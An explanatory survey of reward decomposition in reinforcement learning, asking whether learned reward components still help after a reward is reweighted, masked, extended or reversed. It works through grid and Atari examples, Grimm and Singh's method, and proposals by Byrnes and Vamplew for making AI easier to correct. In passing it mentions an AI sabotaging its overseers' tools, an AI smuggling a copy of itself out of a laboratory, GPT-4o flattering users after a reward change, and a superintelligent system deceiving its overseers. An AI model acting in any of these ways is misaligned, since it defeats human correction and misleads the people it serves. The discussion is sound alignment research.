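# Whether reward decompositions learned in one environment generalise when the environment's reward is later modified

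## Reward components and the ways a reward can change

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number the agent receives after each step, and the reward function is the rule that produces it. In many systems, the reward function is a sum of terms. In the video game Seaquest, for example, the player's submarine earns points for rescuing divers and for shooting sharks. A simulated spacecraft earns points for landing and loses them for crashing or burning fuel. Each term is called a component, and a set of components that adds up to the whole reward is called a reward decomposition.

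Designers often write reward components by hand, but researchers have also trained neural networks to find them when only the total reward is available. Rewards usually change after they are first written, so the question is whether components that a network learned under one reward remain useful under the modified one.

### A small world with four rewards

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor, and the dynamics, which give the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone.

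*Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (Grimm and Singh, 2019) uses a five-by-five grid with a reward in each corner, an example small enough to work out by hand. The states are the 25 squares, and the actions are moves up, down, left and right. When the agent reaches a corner, it collects the reward and jumps to a random square. Only this jump is random. Suppose each corner gives one point and every other square gives zero.

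The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less: a point t steps ahead counts as γ to the power t. With γ = 0.9, a point four steps away is worth about 0.66 now. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and the value function gives the discounted reward that an agent can expect from state s if it follows π:

V(s, π) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], starting from s₀ = s.

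The best policy on the grid is to walk repeatedly to the nearest corner. An agent that does so can expect 3.83 points starting from a square next to a corner and 2.79 starting from the centre. The average over all 25 squares is 3.62.

These numbers depend on the policy as well as the squares. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a 5x5 grid in which every move out of one special square earns 10 points. For an agent that moves at random, the square's value is only 8.8, because the move also takes the agent to the edge of the grid, where it is likely to bump into the wall and lose points. A better policy would raise the square's value under the same reward.

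### Written and learned decompositions

An additive decomposition splits the reward function into n components:

R = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ.

The natural decomposition for the grid has four components, each giving reward at a single corner. Another has two, one for the top corners and one for the bottom corners. Each component i also has a value function Uᵢ(s, π), the expected discounted total of that component for an agent that starts in s and follows π. Expectation is linear, so for any one policy the component values add up to V(s, π).

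Designer-written decompositions are common. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) lists nine components in the Lunar Lander benchmark, including the landing bonus, the crash penalty, two penalties for engine use and terms for staying upright and slow. *SLAC* (2025) describes robot tasks as sums of terms for sub-objectives, where each term typically depends on only a few of the robot's controls. Designers now decompose rewards for language models too. The reward in *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) adds a score for a correct answer to a score for correct format. *What Broke & Why* (2026) sets out a longer sum for a language-model agent, with terms for correctness and grounding minus penalties for cost, redundancy and actions. Every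 term counts whether or not the answer is right.

A reward component does not have to be meaningful to people. One decomposition in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which calls components "channels", separates the reward into its positive and negative parts only because the learning algorithm takes logarithms, which are defined only for positive numbers.

Learning a decomposition from the total reward alone is harder, because infinitely many sets of functions add up to the same R. Grimm and Singh describe two useless decompositions, one that gives every component an equal share R/n and one that puts all of R into the first component and leaves the rest at zero. Their method looks for components that are independently obtainable, meaning that the best policy for one collects little of the others. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*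 (2019) addresses the same problem and calls the components "sub-rewards".

If fuel becomes more expensive, a designer who wrote the reward components by hand can edit the fuel term. When the components are learned, the same change may not correspond to any single component.

### Four ways to modify a reward

A modified reward is a new reward function in the same environment. Most modifications that researchers have studied fall into four kinds, and each has a simple version on the grid.

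| Reward | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reweighting | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Masking (left half only) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Added reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reversed sign | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Reweighting multiplies each component by a new constant, so the reward becomes w₁R₁ + … + wₙRₙ. Barreto, Hou and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* with a commuter choosing between routes to the office. One route has length 4 and passes a café that scores 3 for coffee and 5 for food. With weights of −1.5 on distance, 1 on coffee and 0 on food, the route is worth (−1.5 × 4) + (1 × 3) + (0 × 5) = −3. When the commuter is hungry, the weight on food rises to 1 and the same route is worth 2, although its length and the café's scores are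 unchanged.

Masking keeps the old reward in some states and removes it in the rest. Grimm and Singh did this to three Atari games by giving the agent reward only while it was inside a chosen region of the screen. Suppose that only the left half of the grid still gives reward. With one component per corner, this is a reweighting, with weights of 1 on the left corners and 0 on the right. With two components, top and bottom, the mask cuts each component in half, so no pair of weights can remove the right-hand corners while keeping the left-hand ones. The span of a set of components is all the reward functions that can be written as weighted sums of them. The masked reward is in the span of the four-way split but not the two-way split, though both splits described the original reward perfectly.

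An added reward appears where there was none, such as a point at the centre. The four corner components are all zero there, so no weighted sum of them can represent the new reward. Dividing the old reward into smaller shares does not help, because there is no reward at the centre to divide. A decomposition could represent the new reward only if some of its components were nonzero at the centre and cancelled out in the old total, and the old total gives no reason to expect such components.

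Reversing the sign of a component turns something worth seeking into something to avoid. Algebraically this is a reweighting with a negative weight, so the new reward stays inside the span of the components, but it changes behaviour much more than tripling a weight does. In 2020, Barreto, Hou and their co-authors tested such a case on a 10x10 grid with coffee and food scattered over it. An agent with one policy for seeking coffee and one for seeking food faced a new task that rewarded coffee and penalised food.

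### Why the dynamics stay fixed

In all four cases the squares, the moves and the jump stay the same. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) also holds everything in the Markov decision process constant except the reward, and it treats each new set of weights on a fixed list of features as a new task. Its example is a manufacturer with a stable production line whose selling prices change from month to month. The paper's successor features record how much of each feature a policy will collect, so they rely on the dynamics staying fixed.

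Other researchers also distinguish changes in reward from changes in dynamics. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, treats "same dynamics with different reward" and "different dynamics" as separate categories. It traces the first to a 1997 experiment in which Atkeson and Santamaria changed the reward of a pendulum task after 100 trials. *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning* (2018) separately tests a changed reward, a changed environment and both changes together.

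The separation also has a theoretical basis. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how reward functions are inferred from observed behaviour. They prove that, under the standard models of behaviour, a reward inferred under one set of dynamics is not guaranteed to yield the right optimal policies under another. The error can be as large as their distance measure allows, even if the dynamics differ in only one state.

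For example, suppose a new reward term subtracts 24 points when the jump from a corner of the grid ends at the centre and adds 1 point when it ends on any of the other 24 squares. The term averages zero, so it doesn't change the expected return of any policy, and an observer could not detect it from the agent's behaviour. But if the jump is changed so that it always ends at the centre, the term subtracts 24 points on every visit to a corner, and the best policy is to avoid all four corners. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for a changed discount factor, so γ has to stay fixed too.

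### Components, values and policies

Even with the dynamics fixed, a decomposition can "generalise" in several senses. The components might carry over as functions, so that the new reward is some simple combination of them. The value estimates Uᵢ might carry over, so that the agent need not relearn what each course of action leads to. Or the policies might carry over, because an agent that knows how to reach each corner can use that skill under many rewards.

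Making the top-left corner worth three points leaves the four corner components unchanged as functions, and the new reward is exactly 3R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + R₄. The value estimates also still hold, but only for the old policy of walking to the nearest corner. Under that policy, each component is worth 0.90 on average, and applying the new weights gives a total of 5.43 without any further learning. MacGlashan and colleagues rely on this property. Because the weights are not part of the component value functions, a designer can immediately evaluate a policy under any weighting.

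But 5.43 is the value of the old policy, which is no longer the best one. An agent one step from the top-right corner and three steps from the top-left should now head for the top-left. The best policy for the new reward averages 6.40, with component values of 1.68 for the top-left corner instead of 0.90, and 1.35 for the other three together instead of 2.71. A table of component values learned under the old policy would get all of these wrong, even though the reward components themselves are exactly right. The changes also extend beyond the squares near the altered corner, because values sum future rewards. As *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) notes, changing the reward in a few states can alter values everywhere.

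A reversed sign makes the differences between the component, its policy and its value estimates clearer. The component for the top-left corner is still correct, with a weight of −1, but the policy that was best for it now leads the agent straight to the penalty. Flipping the sign of the value estimates correctly predicts how badly that policy will do. It does not predict how well an agent could do by avoiding the corner, because that depends on the minimum R₁ an agent can collect, and the original training estimated the maximum.

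An old policy may also earn some of a reward that the old components cannot express. When a point appears at the centre, no corner component contains it, so the old value estimates leave it out. But an agent that walks from the bottom right to the top left will pick it up whenever its path crosses the middle.

Some learning systems store values and policies in physically separate parts. In the actor-critic design, a critic estimates values and an actor chooses actions, and the actor adjusts only in response to errors in the critic's predictions. Tsurumi and Morita (2025), in *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods*, put such a system in a maze with a reward in one corner and a punishment in another, then swapped the two after 20 rewarded trials. Both parts then have to unlearn what they learned before the swap, and the actor may still need to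 adapt after the critic has done so.

So the results of an experiment depend on which of the three the experimenters reused. In their masked Atari games, Grimm and Singh gave a new learner the old policies as its actions. At each step the learner picked a policy, which determined the move. The learned components had shaped those policies during the original training but were not used in the test.

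## Why reusable components would help to specify rewards and learn values

People often discover what is wrong with a reward only after training a system on it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces part of the problem to the reward. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted set of reward signals, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company first edited the model's system prompt and then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version, which is a solution only when people are content with an earlier version.

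### Byrnes's proposal

In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes looked for a faster way to correct an AI trained on a faulty reward. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, to learn from reward, and he expects its designers to decide at some point that part of the reward is wrong. Retraining from scratch could be too slow, since he would be surprised if the first AGIs took less than a year to train. The designers could instead change the reward and let the system keep learning, but its behaviour would lag behind the change.

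Byrnes illustrates the lag with an alien who deletes one reward from a person's brain, the pleasure of being admired. Making people laugh stops feeling good, so the person soon gives up joking. Other habits take longer to fade. Someone who became a football fan only to fit in with friends may go on watching for months, because fitting in has to lose its appeal first, then being a fan, and only then football. If designers changed an AI's reward because the old one was dangerous, the danger would last as long as the lag. Byrnes compares this to steering a car, where the wheels have to respond as soon as the driver turns the steering wheel.

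The lag comes from the way many agents learn their value functions. In temporal-difference learning, an agent that moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r updates its estimate for s:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. At α = 1 the agent replaces the old estimate with r + γV(s′). When a reward disappears, the next visit corrects the estimate only for the state just before the reward. Correcting the estimate for the state before that takes another visit, and so on back to the start.

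Byrnes proposes giving the agent each component of the reward separately and having it learn one value function per component, all for the same policy. The agent adds the component values together when it compares plans. Policy learning still uses the total, so the agent behaves exactly as it would with a single value function until somebody intervenes. The designers can remove a component by leaving it out of the sum, which immediately changes every later comparison. They can also reweight the components or replace the sum with another rule. Byrnes suggests the minimum, so that the agent acts only when every component favours the plan.

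He also wanted to make the agent's decisions easier to interpret. Overseers cannot tell from a single high value whether the agent rates a thought highly because it would help to sabotage their tools or for a reason they would endorse. Separate values would at least show them which reward the agent expects to gain.

### The lag in numbers

Suppose a delivery robot passes through five rooms, A to E, in order. It earns 1 point each time it leaves a room, and 10 more when it leaves room E and delivers its package. Every trip ends after five steps, so the example needs no discounting (γ = 1). Room A is worth 15 points and room E is worth 11.

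The designers now remove the delivery reward, so the correct values become 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The table shows the estimates with α = 1, first for a robot with one value function and then for a robot that learned the two components separately and has dropped the delivery component from the sum.

| Trips since the change | One value function (A, B, C, D, E) | Separate values, delivery dropped (A, B, C, D, E) |
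|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15, 14, 13, 12, 11 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| 1 | 15, 14, 13, 12, 1 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| 2 | 15, 14, 13, 2, 1 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| 3 | 15, 14, 3, 2, 1 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| 4 | 15, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| 5 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |

The delay matters if the robot has something else to do. Suppose that before entering room A it can choose another job worth 6 points. It should now take that job, since the walk is worth only 5. The robot with separate values switches immediately, but the robot with one value function makes five more deliveries first, because its estimate for room A stays at 15 until the fifth trip. With a lower learning rate, α = 0.1, it makes 78.

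The single exit in each room makes this example easier for the proposal, because the component values stay correct, whereas on the grid they became outdated once the best route changed.

Byrnes's agent also keeps its old policy for a while. Similarly, a person who no longer enjoyed admiration would still think of jokes, and might sometimes make one out of habit, but the idea would not appeal to them if they thought about it at all. Byrnes argues this is safe enough, because an AGI becomes really dangerous when it comes up with new plans, which almost certainly involves consulting the value function.

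That argument covers only systems that evaluate their options before they act. In the training OpenAI describes, reward signals make highly rated responses more likely. This is policy learning, which Byrnes leaves unchanged. Removing the thumbs-up component from a sum would have left flattering answers as likely as before, unless GPT-4o had compared candidate answers by their component values before replying.

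### What separate values cost

Byrnes guessed that the overhead would be a few percent at most, because using twenty outputs instead of one adds little to a large neural network. He thought separate targets might even be easier to learn. A year later, MacGlashan and colleagues built a system with the same structure for a different purpose, to help engineers diagnose faults in training. It has a single policy and one value output for each reward component written by the designer. It extends soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for controlling simulated robots.

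The straightforward version did significantly worse than the original algorithm across eight benchmark tasks. Part of the reason was that soft actor-critic trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate, because agents tend to overrate the actions they choose. If one network values two components at 6 and 4, and the other values them at 4 and 6, both totals are 10, but taking the lower number for each component gives 8. MacGlashan and colleagues fixed this by taking all the component estimates from whichever network had the lower total. They also changed the training updates to handle components that pull the shared network in different directions. With both corrections, the system did slightly better than the original on average, though its scores varied more. So Byrnes was right that performance need not suffer, but avoiding a loss took more than adding outputs.

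The same team used reweighting to correct a simulated two-legged robot that was learning to stand still on an obstacle course. The robot was learning this because it fell far more often than it walked early in training. When the researchers gradually raised the weight on the falling penalty from 0.01 to 1, the robot made more progress early on.

### Whether planning removes the need

One commenter on Byrnes's post objected that the lag affects only model-free agents, which learn values without learning how the environment works. A model-based agent learns to predict the consequences of its actions, so it can foresee that admiration no longer yields anything and change course at once. Psychologists tell the two kinds of learning apart in mice by changing the reward at the end of a maze and watching whether a mouse has to reach the end several times before it alters its decisions. Byrnes answered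 that "model-based" covers many different designs. He added that the point was moot, since he had come to believe that the brain uses an algorithm much like the one he was proposing.

Experiments have supported the first half of that answer. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022), Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues gave agents a choice of two targets, one worth 4 points and the other 2. After training, they cut the first reward to 1, which made the second target the better choice from almost everywhere. The agents could then gather experience only in a small zone around the first target, so they had to combine the new reward with what they had already learned about the rest of the environment. PlaNet and DreamerV2, two well-known model-based agents, failed to adapt. MuZero, a third, had failed an earlier version of the test.

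A simpler experiment in a grid world helps to explain why. Wan and colleagues compared three model-based agents that had learned the original task about equally well. The only one that adapted used its model to update the values of states all over the grid. Another updated only the state it was in, so most of its values stayed out of date. The third predicted two steps ahead, but its predictions depended on the old policy.

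PlaNet and DreamerV2 also struggled to learn the new reward. Both train on a large store of past experience. With the old data still in the store, DreamerV2 kept overestimating the reward at the first target. When the researchers cleared the store, it learned the new reward there but forgot the rewards everywhere else. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) reports that both agents came close to optimal performance once they discarded only the outdated data from around the change. In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), a standard agent of this family without such a remedy again mispredicted the reward at both targets.

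These agents had a harder task than the one Byrnes has in mind, because they had to discover the change from experience, whereas his designers know which component they want to drop. If the designers could edit the reward function inside a model-based agent directly, they would avoid the problems with stored data, but any agent that relies on learned values to plan would still have out-of-date ones. In a later post, *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes says he expects advanced agents to be of this kind, because they generally judge far-sighted plans by a learned value function. The real reward corrects that function only after the agent has carried out the plan, which is too late if the plan is to smuggle a copy of itself out of the laboratory. The commenter's objection therefore holds for agents that recompute their values from the new reward before acting, which the best-known deep model-based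 agents did not reliably do.

Another commenter pointed out that successor features already do much of what Byrnes wanted, because an agent with them can apply new weights immediately. Byrnes had made only a quick search for earlier work and welcomed the correction. When he updated the post in August 2021, he cited the existing research as a reason to think his idea was practical.

### The wider case for vector rewards

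Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, who give the agent a vector of rewards with one number for each objective, had reached similar conclusions in a different way. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a reply to *Reward is Enough*, in which David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising a single reward could account for all the abilities we associate with intelligence.

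One of their objections is that a weighted sum cannot express some preferences. Suppose an agent can follow three policies, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. If the weights add up to 1, the third policy always scores 4 and at least one of the others scores 5 or more, so no choice of weights leads the agent to the third. Yet people may well prefer it if a score of zero on either objective is unacceptable. Alternating between the first two policies would average (5, 5), but one objective would still score zero each time. An agent that keeps the two scores separate can choose the third policy by applying a different rule, such as Byrnes's minimum.

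They also argue, as Byrnes does, that goals can change, and that an agent that sees only the total reward learns nothing about how it would perform under a different one. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, a version of the argument written for an AI safety forum, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley accept that a model-based agent could keep its knowledge of the dynamics, but think it would still need to observe the new reward many times and would perform badly in the meantime. Their examples of changing goals are public attitudes to climate change, animal rights and public health, all of which have shifted quickly.

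Vamplew and his co-authors propose a more ambitious solution than Byrnes, who keeps one policy because he estimates that learning several would multiply the computation the whole system needs. They want the agent to learn in advance the best policy for every way of trading off the objectives, so that when its goals change it only has to choose another policy from the set. They accept that this takes more computation, and that the extra amount grows with the number of objectives. After a change of goals, their agent would have a policy suited to the new goals, while Byrnes's agent would have an old policy and a better way to judge it.

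Vamplew and colleagues expect designers to need to revise rewards, because people can't be relied on to specify them correctly at the first attempt. The engineers of a self-driving car have to weigh travel time and energy use against harm to passengers, pedestrians and animals, and most engineers are neither ethicists nor lawyers. Vamplew and colleagues therefore propose a cycle in which overseers review what the agent has done and adjust it. If the overseers want a different trade-off, they can select another policy without retraining the agent. If the value estimates were wrong, the agent needs more training. If the review reveals an objective that nobody had listed, the designers may have to change the system itself. Keeping rewards separate makes it easy to change the trade-off but helps little when an objective is missing. Vamplew and colleagues also concede that a superintelligent system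 might deceive its overseers.

A sceptical reader of the forum post asked what the approach offered beyond the obvious consequences of splitting a reward into channels. The authors replied that a single reward is harder to specify, makes the best trade-off harder to learn, and leaves the agent unable to learn about any reward but the current one. The advantages of splitting the reward all depend on someone having already found the right channels. Vamplew and colleagues consider agents that derive their own objectives, much as evolution gave animals separate drives for food and water, but they advise designers to specify the objectives themselves wherever they can.

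### Combining rewards from separate environments

Reusable components could also make a reward easier to write. Designers usually tune one reward until it works in every training environment, and a change that fixes the behaviour in one often spoils it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment and then combines them. Here the environment varies and the true reward stays fixed, the reverse of the cases considered so far, but the method needs the same kind of shared parts.

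Each reward in their experiments is a set of weights on a fixed list of features. The method treats the weights that the designer chose in one environment as evidence about the true weights, a form of value learning, which means inferring what people want instead of requiring them to state it in full. It assumes that a designer whose true weights are θ will choose weights θ̃ in environment M with probability

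P(θ̃ | θ, M) ∝ exp(β R(ξ; θ)),

where ξ is the robot's best course of action in M under θ̃, and R(ξ; θ) is how good that course is by the true weights. A higher β means a more reliable designer. The method multiplies these probabilities across environments, applies Bayes' rule to find which true weights are likely, and has the robot plan with their average. A design made for a room with a vase and no people therefore counts as evidence about vases and leaves the weight on people open.

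Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 online participants in grid worlds and 60 more on a simulated robot arm. The arm had to move around a person and a vase, and participants set weights on its distance from the person's head, the person's torso, the vase and the table. Writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all of them, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. It also led to 69.8% lower regret in new environments, where regret is how far the robot fell short of the best possible true reward.

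The benefit of designing a reward separately for each environment depended on how the problem was divided. In grid worlds with five relevant features, separate design did better when each environment contained three or four of them. When every environment contained all five, designers had to weigh them all at once under either method, and when each contained only two, the task was easy under both. The time saving was clear with five environments but not significant with three, seven or nine. Ratner and colleagues also showed participants the path the robot should take, so the studies measured how well people could express a given goal, which is easier than choosing one.

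The separate designs could be combined only because they all used the same features, which the researchers had chosen. If a cat were asleep on the table, no weights on heads, torsos, vases and tables would make the arm go around the cat specifically.

### Where the components come from

All of these proposals need components that separate the aspects of the reward that people later want to change. Byrnes assumes such components from the start. The programmers supply them, and each one means something different to the programmers. The same condition applies when a system has to serve a new person. A few new weights can describe that person only if people differ in the ways that the components distinguish.

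Even a reward component that people design can combine behaviours that they would later want to weight separately. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward signal meant to give ChatGPT an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, and the habit spread to responses without the personality. OpenAI removed the signal, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and picked up the habit too. Faster reweighting would have helped only partly, because the playful style and the goblins belonged to the same component, and no weight on it could have kept the style while removing the goblins.

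A network that learns components from the total reward lacks even the designer's labels. For the delivery robot, it might learn two equal components, each giving half a point per room and 5 points for the delivery. If the designers drop either component to stop rewarding deliveries, they halve both rewards instead. Room A is then worth 7.5 points, 5 of them for the delivery, and the robot keeps making deliveries rather than taking the 6-point job.

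## The case that components found in one reward can be reused

Grimm and Singh tested reuse most directly. They trained a network to split a game's reward into components, changed the reward, and checked whether anything from the original training still helped. They report that the decompositions "exhibit some form of generalization performance". The strength of this evidence depends on how the method builds its components and which part of the result they reused.

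### A score for decompositions

Grimm and Singh score a decomposition on whether its components can be obtained independently and whether each is worth collecting, which rules out components that are zero everywhere.

Let πⱼ be the best policy for component Rⱼ alone. Then Uᵢ(s, πⱼ) is the amount of component i that an agent collects from state s while it pursues component j. J_nontrivial adds up what each policy collects of its own component, and J_independent adds up what each policy collects of all the others. Both are averages over starting states. The score of a decomposition is the difference:

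J_disentangled = J_nontrivial − J_independent.

On the grid with a point in each corner, suppose that γ = 0.9 and the agent is equally likely to start on any square. With one component per corner, each policy collects an average of 1.76 from its own component and 0.60 from the other three combined. Over four policies, this gives a score of 4.63. Splitting the reward into four equal shares would score −7.24, because each policy would collect as much of every other component as of its own.

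Even with one component per corner, the components are not perfectly independent. The random jump sometimes lands the agent on a corner it was not seeking. And if an agent seeking the top-left corner is next to the bottom-right one, its best move is to step into the bottom-right corner, collect that corner's point and jump, because walking to the top left takes seven steps.

### Sharing out the reward

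The reward network takes a state s and produces one number Fᵢ(s) for each component. A softmax function turns these numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and each component receives its share of the reward in that state:

Rᵢ(s) = R(s) × exp(Fᵢ(s)) / [exp(F₁(s)) + … + exp(Fₙ(s))].

If a state gives a reward of 1 and the network's two outputs are 2 and 0, the components receive 0.88 and 0.12. The components therefore add up to the original reward from the start, and training changes only how it is split between them.

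In this design, all the components in a state have the same sign as the total reward, so the network cannot represent a gain and a loss that occur together. *RD2* describes a grid where an agent can gain 2 points from a treasure and lose 2 points to a monster in the same step. The total is then zero, and because each component is a share of the total, every component is zero too. In the Atari experiments, Grimm and Singh also clipped every reward to between 0 and 1, which removes penalties and makes all rewards of 1 or more equal.

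### The training loop

A separate deep Q-network (DQN) learns the policy for each component. A DQN is a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will lead to, and its policy is to take the action with the highest estimate. The agent picks one of these policies at random and follows it, with some random moves for exploration. All the DQNs learn from the same stored experience, but each is trained on only its own component as the reward.

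Every 20 steps, the program draws a batch of stored states and runs every policy for ten steps from each. It adds up how much of each component each policy collected, then adjusts the reward network to raise the score. Each adjustment changes the components and therefore the best policies for them. In principle the DQNs should finish learning the new best policies before the next adjustment, but that would take far too long, so Grimm and Singh update them a little every four steps.

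Because the runs last only ten steps, the reward network learns nothing from the rewards a policy collects after that, even though a reward 100 steps away still keeps 37% of its value under the discount factor of 0.99 that Grimm and Singh used.

The method also needs an environment that the program can reset to any stored state, since every policy has to start from the same place. This is possible in a game emulator but not for a robot in a kitchen. Lin and colleagues designed RD2 to work without resets, and *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* also presents a method designed to work without them.

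### What the theorems guarantee

Grimm and Singh prove two results about the decompositions that score well. Theorem 1 concerns where the policies go. Suppose the original reward is never negative, and that from state s the policy for component i collects more of that component than the policy for component j does, by a margin greater than C. Then the two policies must spend their time in different states to some degree. If δ measures the difference between their discounted state visits, from 0 for identical visits to 1 for no overlap, then

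δ ≥ (1 − γ)C / (2R_max),

where R_max is the largest reward in any state. The reasoning is that an agent can collect more of a component only by spending more time in the states that pay it.

The guarantee can be weak. From the centre of the grid, the top-left policy collects 1.69 of the top-left component and the bottom-right policy collects 0.21, a margin of about 1.49. With that margin, the theorem guarantees a difference of only 0.07. In their conclusion, Grimm and Singh write that the policies "occupy non-overlapping states", which is a stronger claim than their theorem supports.

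Theorem 2 shows that, under certain conditions, the best decomposition gives the whole reward in each state to a single component. Grimm and Singh call such a decomposition saturated.

Because the components add up to the original reward, J_nontrivial and J_independent together equal the total reward that all the policies collect. If that total stays the same, raising J_nontrivial lowers J_independent by the same amount. The designer can raise J_nontrivial by giving each state's reward to the component whose policy visits that state most. The policies then adapt to the new components, which may change the total, and the proof works only if that change is small compared with the gain in J_nontrivial. The theorem also assumes that every term in the score has the same weight, which was not true in the experiments.

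A saturated decomposition sorts the rewarding states into groups, and each component is the original reward restricted to one group. As with the top and bottom components on the grid, a weighted sum of the components can match a masked reward only if the mask keeps or removes each group as a whole.

### Results on the grid

With four components, the method assigned one to each corner. With three, it assigned one to both top corners and one to each bottom corner. With two, it assigned one to the corners in each half of the grid.

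Some runs failed. In one, all four corners ended up in the same component and the other three components were zero everywhere. In another, three corners shared a component, the fourth had its own, and two components were empty. Both failures happened early in training. If a component shrinks to zero before its DQN has learned to reach any reward, the DQN has nothing to learn from, and the component may never recover. The failures were visible in the score, which dropped in the failed runs and kept rising in the successful one.

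To make such failures rarer, Grimm and Singh changed the weights in J_nontrivial so that the components with the least value count most. The weight on component i is

10 × exp(−2Uᵢ) / [exp(−2U₁) + … + exp(−2Uₙ)],

where each Uᵢ is the value of component i under its own policy. If four components are worth 3, 1, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.02, 1.06, 1.06 and 7.85, so most of the pressure goes to reviving the empty one. This worked best of the weightings they tried.

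The two-component result is odd, because a different split would have scored higher. With γ = 0.9 and equal weights, separating the top corners from the bottom corners scores 3.42, while pairing diagonally opposite corners scores 4.81. An agent rewarded at two opposite corners is never more than four steps from one of them, whereas an agent rewarded at the two top corners can be six steps away. Grimm and Singh trained with other settings, so the comparison is only a guide. But it suggests that neighbouring rewards may have been grouped together partly because neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar states.

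### Results on Atari games

Grimm and Singh then used the method on three Atari games, Pacman, Seaquest and Assault, with two, three, five and eight components. To measure saturation, they took the largest component's share of the reward in each rewarding state and rescaled it so that equal shares score 0 and a reward assigned entirely to one component scores 1. Average scores ranged from 0.940, for Seaquest with five components, to 0.995, for Assault with two. The Seaquest score means that the largest of the five shares averaged about 95%. The reward therefore went almost entirely to one component at a time, as Theorem 2 predicts, even though the weights in the experiments were unequal.

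They also mapped where each component gave reward by letting an agent play at random for 100,000 steps and recording the player's position whenever it earned a reward (in Assault, the horizontal position of the player's laser). Each component generally gave reward in its own region of the screen. The regions were clearest with few components but were still visible with eight.

The comparison method, from *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017), ignores the reward. It learns a set of features that describe the state and a policy for each feature, favouring policies that change their own feature but not the others. Its measure of success, selectivity, is the change in one feature after a single action divided by the total change in all features.

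On the corner grid, this method learned four policies that each repeat one move (up, down, left or right), while Grimm and Singh's method learned four that each walk to a different corner. On the Atari games, Grimm and Singh compared the average reward that each method's policies earned.

| Components | Pacman, Grimm and Singh | Pacman, controllable factors | Seaquest, Grimm and Singh | Seaquest, controllable factors | Assault, Grimm and Singh | Assault, controllable factors |
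|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 194.06 | 109.77 | 57.95 | 4.17 | 178.07 | 27.10 |
| 3 | 170.75 | 92.32 | 39.09 | 9.14 | 152.20 | 30.34 |
| 5 | 98.18 | 75.64 | 31.25 | 2.36 | 136.87 | 26.84 |
| 8 | 65.43 | 72.15 | 21.62 | 9.22 | 78.91 | 36.42 |

Grimm and Singh's policies earned more in every case except Pacman with eight components. Their averages fell as the number of components rose, probably because each policy then optimised a smaller part of the reward.

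Grimm and Singh also measured how much each policy's choice of action varied with the state. Their own policies scored between 0.102 and 0.278, while the controllable-factor policies scored at most 0.012. They found this surprising, but selectivity rewards the effect of a single action, and a policy that always moves up can score well on it from almost anywhere.

The comparison shows that a method with access to the reward finds policies that earn more reward. It provides little evidence about reuse, because Grimm and Singh did not test the controllable-factor policies on a changed reward.

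### The modified-reward test

In the masked versions of these games, which gave reward only in one region of the screen, the new learner was a DQN that chose among two, three, five or eight of the old policies. Grimm and Singh compared it with an ordinary DQN that learned the same masked game by choosing among the game's own actions.

In Seaquest and Assault, the agent that chose among old policies learned faster than the ordinary DQN and finished with a competitive score. Adding components generally helped in these two games but did not reliably help in Pacman, where the results were less consistent.

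The same agents again learned faster than the ordinary DQN when they played the original versions of Seaquest and Assault, but their final scores were lower. Grimm and Singh expected the lower scores because an agent that can only choose among a few policies cannot do everything the game's own actions allow. They suggest that the agents started fast because the old policies were already good at earning the game's reward.

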